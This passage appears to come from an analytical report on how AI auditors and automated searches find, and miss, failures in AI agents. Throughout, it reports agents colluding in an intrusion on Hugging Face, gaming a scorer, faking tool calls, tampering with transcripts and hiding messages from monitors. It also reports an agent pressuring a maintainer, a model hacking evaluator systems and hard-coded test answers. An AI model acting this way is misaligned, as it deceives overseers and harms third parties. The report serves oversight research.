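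With a well-developed rubric and enough computing power, searches of this kind can find many failures. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) found more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open models and published over 175,000 transcripts. One model encouraged a user to kill himself to save his family money. Another answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Some patterns appear in 1% of responses to a given prompt and others in nearly all of them. The searches also exploited gaps in the rubrics. An early judge counted putting ice on the skin as self-harm, and people had to review several rounds of results before the rubrics were reliable.

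The Russian answer is good evidence for the view that the cost of asking questions limits oversight, since it is hard to imagine anyone writing a rubric for it. But Chowdhury and colleagues searched only within broad headings they had chosen, such as harm to users and misinformation, and only for behaviour that a single message can trigger, so their search could not find an agent that goes wrong only after three hours of work.

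Three other methods make it easier to measure a failure, but only one that somebody has already defined. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix a small model with a less safe version of itself so that harmful responses turn up more often, then correct for the mixing. If the same saving held for a one-in-a-million failure, an overseer could use 100,000 runs instead of three million. Jones (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, uses small tests to predict which failures will emerge when a model handles up to a thousand times as many queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that works even on models that outsiders can reach only through a developer's interface. Its estimates agreed closely with plain sampling where the two could be compared, but the paper does not check its estimates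 for much rarer events.

### Different auditors, different failures

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in 2025, needs no special training. An AI auditor starts from a short description of a scenario, talks to the system it is examining over several turns, and makes up the results of any tools the system tries to use. A second AI model grades the conversation. Other researchers have used Petri to look for misbehaviour in several models, and sometimes to estimate how common it is.

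Those estimates depend heavily on the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the rate of a behaviour can change with the background material the auditor receives. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri with an auditor that tests real command-line agents, whose actions take effect. On a scale of harm and risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 under Petri and 82.1 under ANCHOR. Giving Petri ANCHOR's tasks and a stronger auditor model made no real difference, and ANCHOR's developers attribute the gap to their specially trained auditor and the software around it. The developers chose the comparison themselves, and a high score shows what a determined auditor can get a model to do, not what it does for ordinary users. Still, an overseer who had used only Petri would have thought Claude Haiku 4.5 fairly safe.

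Tests like these can compare auditors but can't show what all of them missed. For that, researchers need systems with known faults. In an earlier exercise, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model, and three of four teams of people found it using various tools. Anthropic then replaced the teams with AI agents. Researchers can rerun the exercise with agents as often as they like, but people can't repeat it once they know the answer.

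Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this on a larger scale. They trained 14 behaviours into copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

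| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue a piece of raw text | About 35% |
| The same, with a helper model writing many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus the results of a Petri search | 30.9% |
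| Chat, plus altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools automatically asked many varied questions. This supports the view that price limits questioning, because cheap computing makes variety affordable. But a low price didn't ensure that the investigator asked questions. In two-thirds of the runs where it had the raw-text tool without a helper, it never used the tool, even though using it carried no extra charge.

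Petri did slightly worse than ordinary chat overall, but it found different things. With Petri's results, the investigator identified a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. It identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve chances for high-stakes sabotage, and investigators who read its results spent their time on ideas such as self-preservation. They also asked the model about a third as many questions themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues used the standard scenarios. A set written for these 14 behaviours would probably have done better, but an overseer could write it only by already knowing what to look for.

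The investigator often had the evidence it needed and still failed. One model had learned to write fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to programming problems and their input and output formats, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a guess is easy but coming up with the right one is hard.

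Repeating the investigation can partly make up for this. With ordinary chat, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. If that is the true rate, 47 runs would give a 95% chance of finding the bias at least once. They would also produce 470 guesses that somebody would have to test.

### What implanted faults can show

Implanting known faults in a model is one of the few ways to measure how much an auditor misses. AuditBench also shows that an auditor's success depends heavily on how the fault was implanted. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A company that tested its auditors only on the easiest group would greatly overestimate their ability to find faults.

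These figures don't show what share of natural failures an investigator would find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small and recognisable part of a model, which may make an implanted fault easier to find than one that emerges gradually. The investigator also worked from the premise that each model had something to find. In real use there may be no fault, or several, and nobody confirms whether any of the ten guesses is right. Researchers can implant only faults they have thought of, so the method can't measure how well an investigator finds faults that nobody has anticipated.

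Failures found in simulated situations are closer to natural ones, because nobody trained the models to fail. Anthropic (2026) put models from six developers into controlled scenarios to look for harmful acts by agents. It compares the results with a real case in which a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure the volunteer into accepting it. The simulations show that models can act badly without being trained to, but they too can reveal failures only in situations that researchers thought to build.

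### How the search terms changed the Hugging Face case

The number of transcripts METR's investigators received depended on how OpenAI searched its records. OpenAI assembled their early set of about 285 transcripts by looking for steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or the vulnerabilities that agents used. For the investigators' last visit, it ran a simpler search for the message board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. This gave 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the early set. The first search had also included the board's address among its signs of intrusion, so the difference came from how OpenAI selected transcripts as well as from the words it searched for.

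The 285 early transcripts left out more than 400 of the roughly 700 attackers, even if every transcript came from an attacker. They also showed little about the roughly 500 agents that used the board without joining the attack. From the early set, METR could tell that agents were cooperating but was very unsure how sophisticated the cooperation was. The fuller set let the investigators trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They learned that the attack had grown out of large joint projects to fool the test's scoring system, and that agents had faked some of their tool calls. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of one project, was an agent's name.

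The choice of what to search the transcripts for mattered as much. A search for deception failed to pick up the faked tool calls. METR found some while following up that search, then wrote a new search for transcript tampering and identified at least 96 cases. The new search still missed the faking by the agent that had founded the message board. At least 20% of the agents were "interested in tampering" under a narrow definition and about 50% under looser criteria, so either figure should be quoted with its definition.

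METR also discovered a hidden channel by accident, in which agents wrote notes into the labels of stored files. Its search for agents that communicated outside the main board missed the channel, but a separate search for agents that tried to delete messages found it.

At the upper estimate of $26 per transcript, each search of the full set cost at most about $34,000. The extra questions found different kinds of failures, and METR could ask twelve because OpenAI supplied the computing. But people came up with the tampering search after following up an odd result, and a dozen more deception searches worded like the first would probably not have replaced it.

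### What searches tend to miss

Automated searches readily find failures that are fairly common, visible in the text, easy to name and quick to confirm. For example, when an agent looks up an answer online, the search and the answer both appear in the text, and a person can check the passage in a minute. Rarity alone is less of an obstacle if the failure is obvious once seen, such as an agent deleting a database. Kirgis and colleagues, who give this example, advise designing searches for such failures to miss as little as possible, because false alarms are easy to dismiss.

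Harm that happens after the transcript ends is much harder to find. A transcript can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but not whether the user followed it. It can also show that an agent's code passed every test, but an AI reader can only guess whether the software's maintainers would accept that code. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed.

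Patterns spread over many runs are hard to find if each AI reader sees one transcript at a time. In the Hugging Face case, a single transcript might show only an agent accepting a small job from another agent. The joint projects became clear only after METR linked the messages. It would also be hard to notice from single transcripts if a hundred agents each gave a stranger one harmless fact about a customer, and the facts together identified the customer.

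Automated investigation can't find unlogged activity by reading the logs, however little that reading costs. In the Hugging Face case, some agents passed files to one another through outside services, and resets of the agents' software erased parts of many transcripts. During one of AISI's tests, a model facing an impossible task tried to break into AISI's systems by running code on an outside service. A security alert drew attention to the attempt, which is a good reason to compare transcripts with other records.

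A search can also miss a record that is in the data. When METR had only the early set of transcripts, it picked out 15 messages about the attack, looked for the agents that wrote them, and found three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and found six.

Failures that nobody has thought to name may be the largest group, though their number is unknown. CAISI's "other" category is one attempt to catch them. METR took a more open approach by asking an AI agent to look through the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of the agent's claims were wrong, but it did find some striking conflicts between agents.

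### Searching by name or sorting into groups

With clustering, investigators don't have to name a failure in advance. An AI model writes a short description of each record, software groups similar descriptions, and people look through the groups for anything strange. *TraceDance* (2026) did this with 20,000 real sessions from two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A cheap model wrote one phrase for each session's subject and another for its task, software sorted each set of phrases into 20 groups, and a stronger model named the groups.

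With 20 groups, the average one holds 1,000 sessions. If 20 sessions contain the same failure and all fall into one group of that size, a person who reads 20 random sessions from the group has only a one-in-three chance of seeing a case. The descriptions also covered what each session was about, not how the agent behaved, and for very long sessions they used only the early part. TraceDance tested for bad behaviour using a catalogue written in advance, with entries such as blaming the environment for a failure the agent caused.

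Researchers often cluster only some of the records they collect. *When Agents Talk* (2026) collected 228,684 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but clustered only the 4,943 with the most comments, about 2%, and required each cluster to contain at least ten posts. This is a sensible way to learn what the agents mostly discuss, but it would be a poor way to find three agents quietly planning a fraud.

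We can compare the costs of two ways to investigate 20,000 sessions, using invented prices. Searching for one named failure requires a close automated reading of each session, at 10 cents each, and flags 100 sessions for people to read. Clustering needs only a short description of each session, at 2 cents each, but people then read 20 sessions from each of 40 groups, or 800 in total. Each session a person reads takes ten minutes, at $100 an hour.

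| | Search for one named failure | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| AI reading | $2,000 | $400 |
| Human reading | $1,700 | $13,300 |
| **Total** | **$3,700** | **$13,700** |

Clustering costs a little less than four named searches, which seems reasonable for an overseer who doesn't know what to look for. But if AI reading became free, a named search would cost less than half as much, while clustering would cost only 3% less. Cheaper computing therefore helps overseers look for known failures much more than it helps them discover unknown ones, unless AI models also become good at noticing what is strange in a group. METR's open-ended search suggests that models were not yet reliable at this in mid-2026.

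Hodoscope reduces the work left to people by comparing groups of runs. Zhong and colleagues used it to discover a new weakness in the Commit0 programming test with little human reading, and reported it to the test's maintainers. However, the method needs a suitable comparison. If every model in the records misbehaves in the same way, that behavior won't stand out.

### Comparing findings with later incidents

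The evidence so far partly supports each side. Asking more questions has turned up different failures, but usually when someone changed the kind of question or the records it covered. A direct test would compare the failures that automated searches find with those later discovered in other ways.

A company could give the same six months of records to two teams, one with ten times the budget of the other. Each team would give an outsider a dated list of its findings. Over the following year, the outsider would collect and sort every incident from those six months that users, customers, security staff or other companies reported.

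| Where the incident turns up | What a large number would suggest |
|---|---|
| On both teams' lists | A small budget is enough for failures like these |
| Only on the larger team's list | Price was the limit, especially if these are new kinds of failure |
| In the records, but on neither list | The teams asked the wrong questions or misread the answers |
| Nowhere in the records | The company needs better logs, or overseers need wider access |

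The teams would have to work without seeing the incident reports, and the company would have to let the outsider publish the totals. The test would also favour failures that people notice and complain about, such as a double charge, over those that nobody has discovered, such as a hidden data leak.

The overlap between what two search methods find gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. If a set of named searches finds 60 kinds of failure, clustering finds 30, and 15 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 60 × 30 / 15, or 120. Together the two methods have found 75, so about 45 remain. The estimate assumes that a failure missed by one method is no more likely to be missed by the other. Both methods miss unlogged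 failures, so the true total would probably be higher, and only reports from outside the records could show by how much.

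## Whether AI auditors can be trusted

Having AI do the reading saves money only if people can rely on its answers without repeating most of the work. Otherwise the overseer ends up with wrong conclusions that nobody caught. The Hugging Face investigation is a good case to study because METR published an account of what its AI auditors got wrong and what METR couldn't check.

### Errors and slant

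The auditors' mistakes included the incomplete chart and the invented differences between datasets described earlier. In one search, an auditor also dated a case of record tampering to before the main message board existed, a date METR now thinks is wrong. METR expects its thousand or so pages of AI analysis to contain other errors it didn't catch. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes it found. Rewording the auditors' instructions helped somewhat.

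Some answers were easy to test. AI auditors had helped write the software that estimated when each action took place. The investigators checked it about 139,000 times by hiding a known time, estimating it from the others and comparing the two. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also overstated the software's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster together.

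Nobody can run a test like that on a claim about why an agent joined the attack, so somebody has to read the transcript. Reading even 1% of the full set of transcripts would take about 400 working days. At the hypothetical $2,000 a day used earlier, that would cost $800,000, twice the value of METR's computing credits.

People can test AI auditors with less work by checking a random sample of their findings. If people check 300 findings and all are correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the auditors' findings are wrong. This check doesn't measure how many failures the auditors missed. To estimate that, the overseer can plant known failures in the records and count how many the auditors find. If the auditors find 90 out of 100, they probably find between 83% and 94% of failures of that kind.

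Bias is harder to deal with than random error. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used as an auditor, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacker with stolen credentials had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI auditor's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI auditor, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares this reasoning to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

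METR worries that the summaries described the agents' motives too charitably and also exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. A reader therefore can't correct for the slant just by assuming things were worse than described.

More readings by the same model don't remove a slant. If each reading has a typical random error of *σ* and all readings share a slant of *b*, the typical error of the average of *n* readings is

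√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Suppose auditors score the seriousness of an action from 1 to 5, with a random error of one point and a bias of one point that they all share. A single reading is typically off by 1.4 points and the average of twelve by 1.04, and adding more readings can't bring the error below 1. METR's second auditor ran on the same model as the first, so its agreement was weak evidence that the first was right. People have to read the original passages behind any story that supports an important conclusion, and METR says it could not do this for a number of the stories in its account.

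### An auditor that took part in the incident

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and about a tenth of the transcripts in the fuller set came from it. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have caught a lie. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and METR thought that reading about this might make the model more likely to collude again.

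A model can also judge its own work leniently without any plan to deceive. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions such as changes to software. The models were more lenient when they rated an action in the same conversation in which they had taken it than when they saw it in a new conversation, presented as coming from a user. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them.

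The bias also made the ratings less informative. In a new conversation, a model had a 99% chance of rating working code above faulty code. That fell to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to come from the layout of the conversation and from the model recognising its own recent work.

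A developer can easily remedy this bias by showing the model the action in a new conversation. The bias was probably weak in METR's auditors, because they were reading records of other runs. Khullar and colleagues found it much weaker, or absent, when models rated actions by people or other models. A company that tests its monitor on old examples could therefore overestimate how well the monitor will judge its own actions in use.

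Deliberate deception is harder to test for. Checking a random sample of findings would catch an auditor that invents some, as long as it can't tell which ones people will check. Planting failures for the auditor to find would show whether it leaves things out, unless it recognises them as planted. An auditor from another developer has less obvious reason to protect the agents, but OpenAI treated the agents' raw reasoning as a trade secret and would probably not have sent it to a competitor's servers. OpenAI could avoid that problem by running a model with public weights on its own machines.

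### Two auditors that miss the same things

How much a second auditor adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each auditor misses a share *p* of failures, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then together they miss

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

When each auditor misses 10% of failures (*p* = 10%), two independent auditors both miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 failures, of which the first auditor misses 100, and assumes that the second auditor's reading costs $10,000.

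| Correlation between misses | Extra failures the second auditor finds | Failures both miss | Cost of each extra failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | $111 |
| 0.24 | 68 | 32 | $147 |
| 0.39 | 55 | 45 | $182 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | $222 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 82 | $556 |

A second auditor is still useful at a correlation of 0.5, but an overseer who assumed the two were independent would badly underestimate how many failures remained. The fish-population method described earlier also assumes independence, so its estimate is too low. Each auditor finds 900 failures and 855 appear on both lists, so the method gives a total of 900 × 900 / 855, or about 947. The two auditors have found 945 between them, so the overseer would conclude that two failures were left, when there were 55.

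*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

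Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of effectively independent votes:

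*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, and the best single judge did almost as well, at 71.8%. A majority of independent judges was predicted to be right 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

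People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the errors the models share may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found nearly the same number of effective votes when the models had to choose the better of two answers. Models' errors may overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while those among human forecasters are usually about 0.1 to 0.3.

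Using models from different developers doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing judges from different model families. Retraining the same model from a different random start was worse. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second version added the equivalent of only 0.11 of a judge.

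Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found a more promising remedy. Their 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes by a measure like Kohli's. They then took small panels of the most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with judges whose errors were less similar. The replacements ranked 15th to 32nd in accuracy, and the judges they replaced were all in the top six. A measure of the panels' diversity rose by between 25% and 56%, and their accuracy rose slightly. The best second auditor may be a weaker and cheaper model, provided it makes different mistakes.

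None of these studies measured auditors reading long agent transcripts, so we don't know which row of the table applies to that work. An overseer can find out by planting failures and counting how many both auditors miss.

### Favouring their own kind

Shared training may also make an auditor lenient towards related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) make 9,312 judgments on pairs of answers written by other models. The researchers compared the support a family's answers got from a judge of the same family with the support they got from the other judges, so that better answers wouldn't look like favouritism. Every family favoured its own, by margins ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

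Familiarity may explain much of this effect. The judges could more easily predict text from their own model family, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. Earlier results were mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Goel and colleagues found a wider version of the same bias, in which judges gave higher scores to any model that made mistakes similar to their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

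A bias of a few percentage points could change the verdict on a borderline case but would rarely hide an obvious crime. The order of the answers mattered far more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55% of cases. An overseer who asks an AI auditor which of two runs was worse should therefore ask twice, reversing the order the second time, which doubles the amount the auditor has to read. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company but haven't yet published an answer.

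### When the audited system can answer back

An auditor may also change its verdict because of what the audited system tells it. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rohit Krishnan describes a 2026 experiment with 150 borderline cases, including purchasing decisions and requests for special access to data. In each case, an AI model defended a decision with some evidence, but not enough to satisfy the written policy. An AI auditor gave a first verdict in private. In most versions of the experiment, the defending model then responded, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

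Without a response from the model, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When the model could respond, the auditor switched from objecting to approving in 12% of cases, although the model had supplied no new evidence. In one case, a company wanted to release an AI model that had passed its overall test but did badly for some small-business customers. The auditor objected at first, but approved the release after the model defending it admitted the weakness, offered to disclose it and suggested that later tests could deal with it.

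The comparison is based on few cases. If the true rate of wrong approvals were 12% with or without a response, 25 cases would still include none about 4% of the time. A response probably does have an effect, but its size is uncertain.

Reminding the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence cut the failure rate from 12% to 4%. All the remaining failures concerned what a company must disclose about a model, especially in cases where the model could read the auditor's full reasoning and reply to the exact point in doubt. Keeping that reasoning private would be an easy precaution. Krishnan also suggests a rule that an auditor may withdraw an objection only if it receives the missing evidence or explains why the evidence is no longer needed. He concedes that this rule would sometimes block a fair clarification, and that it can be hard to say what counts as new evidence.

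METR's auditors couldn't exchange messages with the agents they were investigating. But they read millions of words in which those agents explained and justified what they were doing, and this may have influenced the auditors in much the same way as exchanging messages could have.

### Falsified records and refused ones

METR found falsified entries in about 7% of its transcripts, and all of them were small and obvious tests. It looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but it can't rule them out because a successful one would be hard to detect. In the cases METR found, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read their transcripts, and they showed no sign of trying to fool people. AI auditors are therefore similar to the scorer these agents were trying to fool.

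Logs that the audited system can't change are the best protection. In this case, many agents edited log files they could reach, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so the edits didn't change what METR read. Separate storage did not stop agents from putting false information into the transcripts, however. To catch that, an overseer has to compare the transcripts with outside records.

Overseers also need to copy records quickly. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the messages, but they could have done so fairly easily.

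An auditor may also decline to read the records, as two Claude models did in Hall and Thompson's tests. METR had a related problem at OpenAI, where safeguards against using the model for hacking interfered with METR's analysis of a hacking incident. OpenAI gave the investigators access to the model without those safeguards, and METR calls this access crucial. An investigator without the developer's cooperation would have to find another model.

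An overseer can see when an AI auditor refuses to read a transcript, but the refusals may not be random. Suppose an auditor refuses to read 1% of a million transcripts because they contain dangerous material, and half of the 1,000 failures are among them. Even if it reads everything else perfectly, it can find only 500. An overseer should count refusals and treat each one as a possible failure. At ten minutes each, people would need almost 1,700 hours to read the 10,000 refused transcripts, so another AI model would have to read them first.

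### The price of checking

The table shows estimates of what the main checks would have cost in an investigation the size of METR's. The estimates assume that a person needs 20 minutes to check a finding and two hours to write a convincing planted failure, and that their time costs $2,000 per eight-hour day.

| Check | Working days | Cost | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check 300 random findings | 12.5 | $25,000 | Failures the auditors never reported |
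| People plant 100 known failures | 25 | $50,000 | Misses of other kinds of failure |
| A second model rereads a tenth of the transcripts | Few | $40,000 | Failures both models miss |
| **Total** | **At least 37.5** | **$115,000** | |

The checks would have added less than 30% to the $400,000 spent on computing. But they would have taken at least 37.5 working days, and the investigators had only 18 on the premises. A company or an evaluator could do some of this work in advance by keeping a stock of planted failures ready for the next incident.

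Smaller, specialised auditors would be cheaper to run, so an overseer could afford to have several of them read everything. They may also make different mistakes from larger models, since Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size tend to share errors. But auditors built from the same base model would probably miss many of the same problems, and the overseer would have to validate each one separately. Small models may also be unable to follow long and complicated work, which was difficult even for METR's much larger model.

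Kohli also cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that there is a limit to how much human checking an AI judge can replace. If the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no statistical correction for its bias can reduce the number of human-checked answers an evaluation needs by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 human-checked answers without the judge still needs at least 500 with it. This limit applies to measuring how well a model performs, but not to finding individual failures, where a single confirmed example is useful however the overseer found it.

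### How financial auditors rely on specialists and software

Financial auditors regularly depend on work they couldn't do themselves. International standards let them use a specialist, such as an actuary or a property valuer, but the auditors must assess whether the specialist is competent and objective, agree what the specialist will do, and evaluate the result, including its assumptions and source data. The auditor remains solely responsible for the final opinion.

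METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have met these conditions. METR knew the model had poor judgement, could evaluate only part of its work and had reason to doubt its objectivity. An accountant could hardly hire someone who had taken part in a suspected fraud to investigate it. However, METR kept responsibility for its conclusions and told readers about the problem.

In the UK, audit firms must make sure that their software tools are properly developed, maintained and used. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council, the country's audit regulator, examined how the six largest firms do this. It found that all six tested tools before use, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. However, some firms had no written policy for part of the process, and only two stated a tool's limitations in the paperwork that approved it. The firms were still developing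 ways to monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Accountancy Age reported this last finding more bluntly, under the headline *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025).

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists five ways a language model's output can be deficient: invented information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. METR encountered at least the first three. The guidance also warns that small errors can grow as one AI component passes its work to another. METR faced this risk too, since its AI auditors often managed large groups of other AI agents. The list does not include deliberate deception, an understandable omission in guidance for accountants, whose software has usually not taken part in the events being audited.

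The guidance warns that people can misuse even correct output. If an AI tool finds and summarises the sections of a contract that deal with leases, for example, a hurried auditor may mistake the result for a summary of the whole contract. The FRC's remedies are careful design, testing before use, staff training and human review. An accounting firm can spread the cost of testing a tool over many audits, but METR had to write new searches within days for an incident unlike any before it. An evaluator that does many investigations could test and approve some of its searches beforehand, as accounting firms do with their tools, and disclose which ones it had to improvise.

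### METR's own verdict

Although METR has less confidence in the results, it concludes that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time without AI. According to Albergotti, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, semi-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". Albergotti takes the case as evidence that AI is not yet good enough to keep other AI in check and that far too little money has gone into the tools.

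Some of METR's findings deserve more confidence than others. Its estimate of how complete its transcripts were is among the most reliable, because a separate method gave a consistent figure for the activity lost when agents' software was reset. The figure of about 700 attackers depended on an AI search of every transcript. The accounts of what agents thought and intended are the most vulnerable to bias, because they depended most on what AI auditors chose to quote and how they described it.
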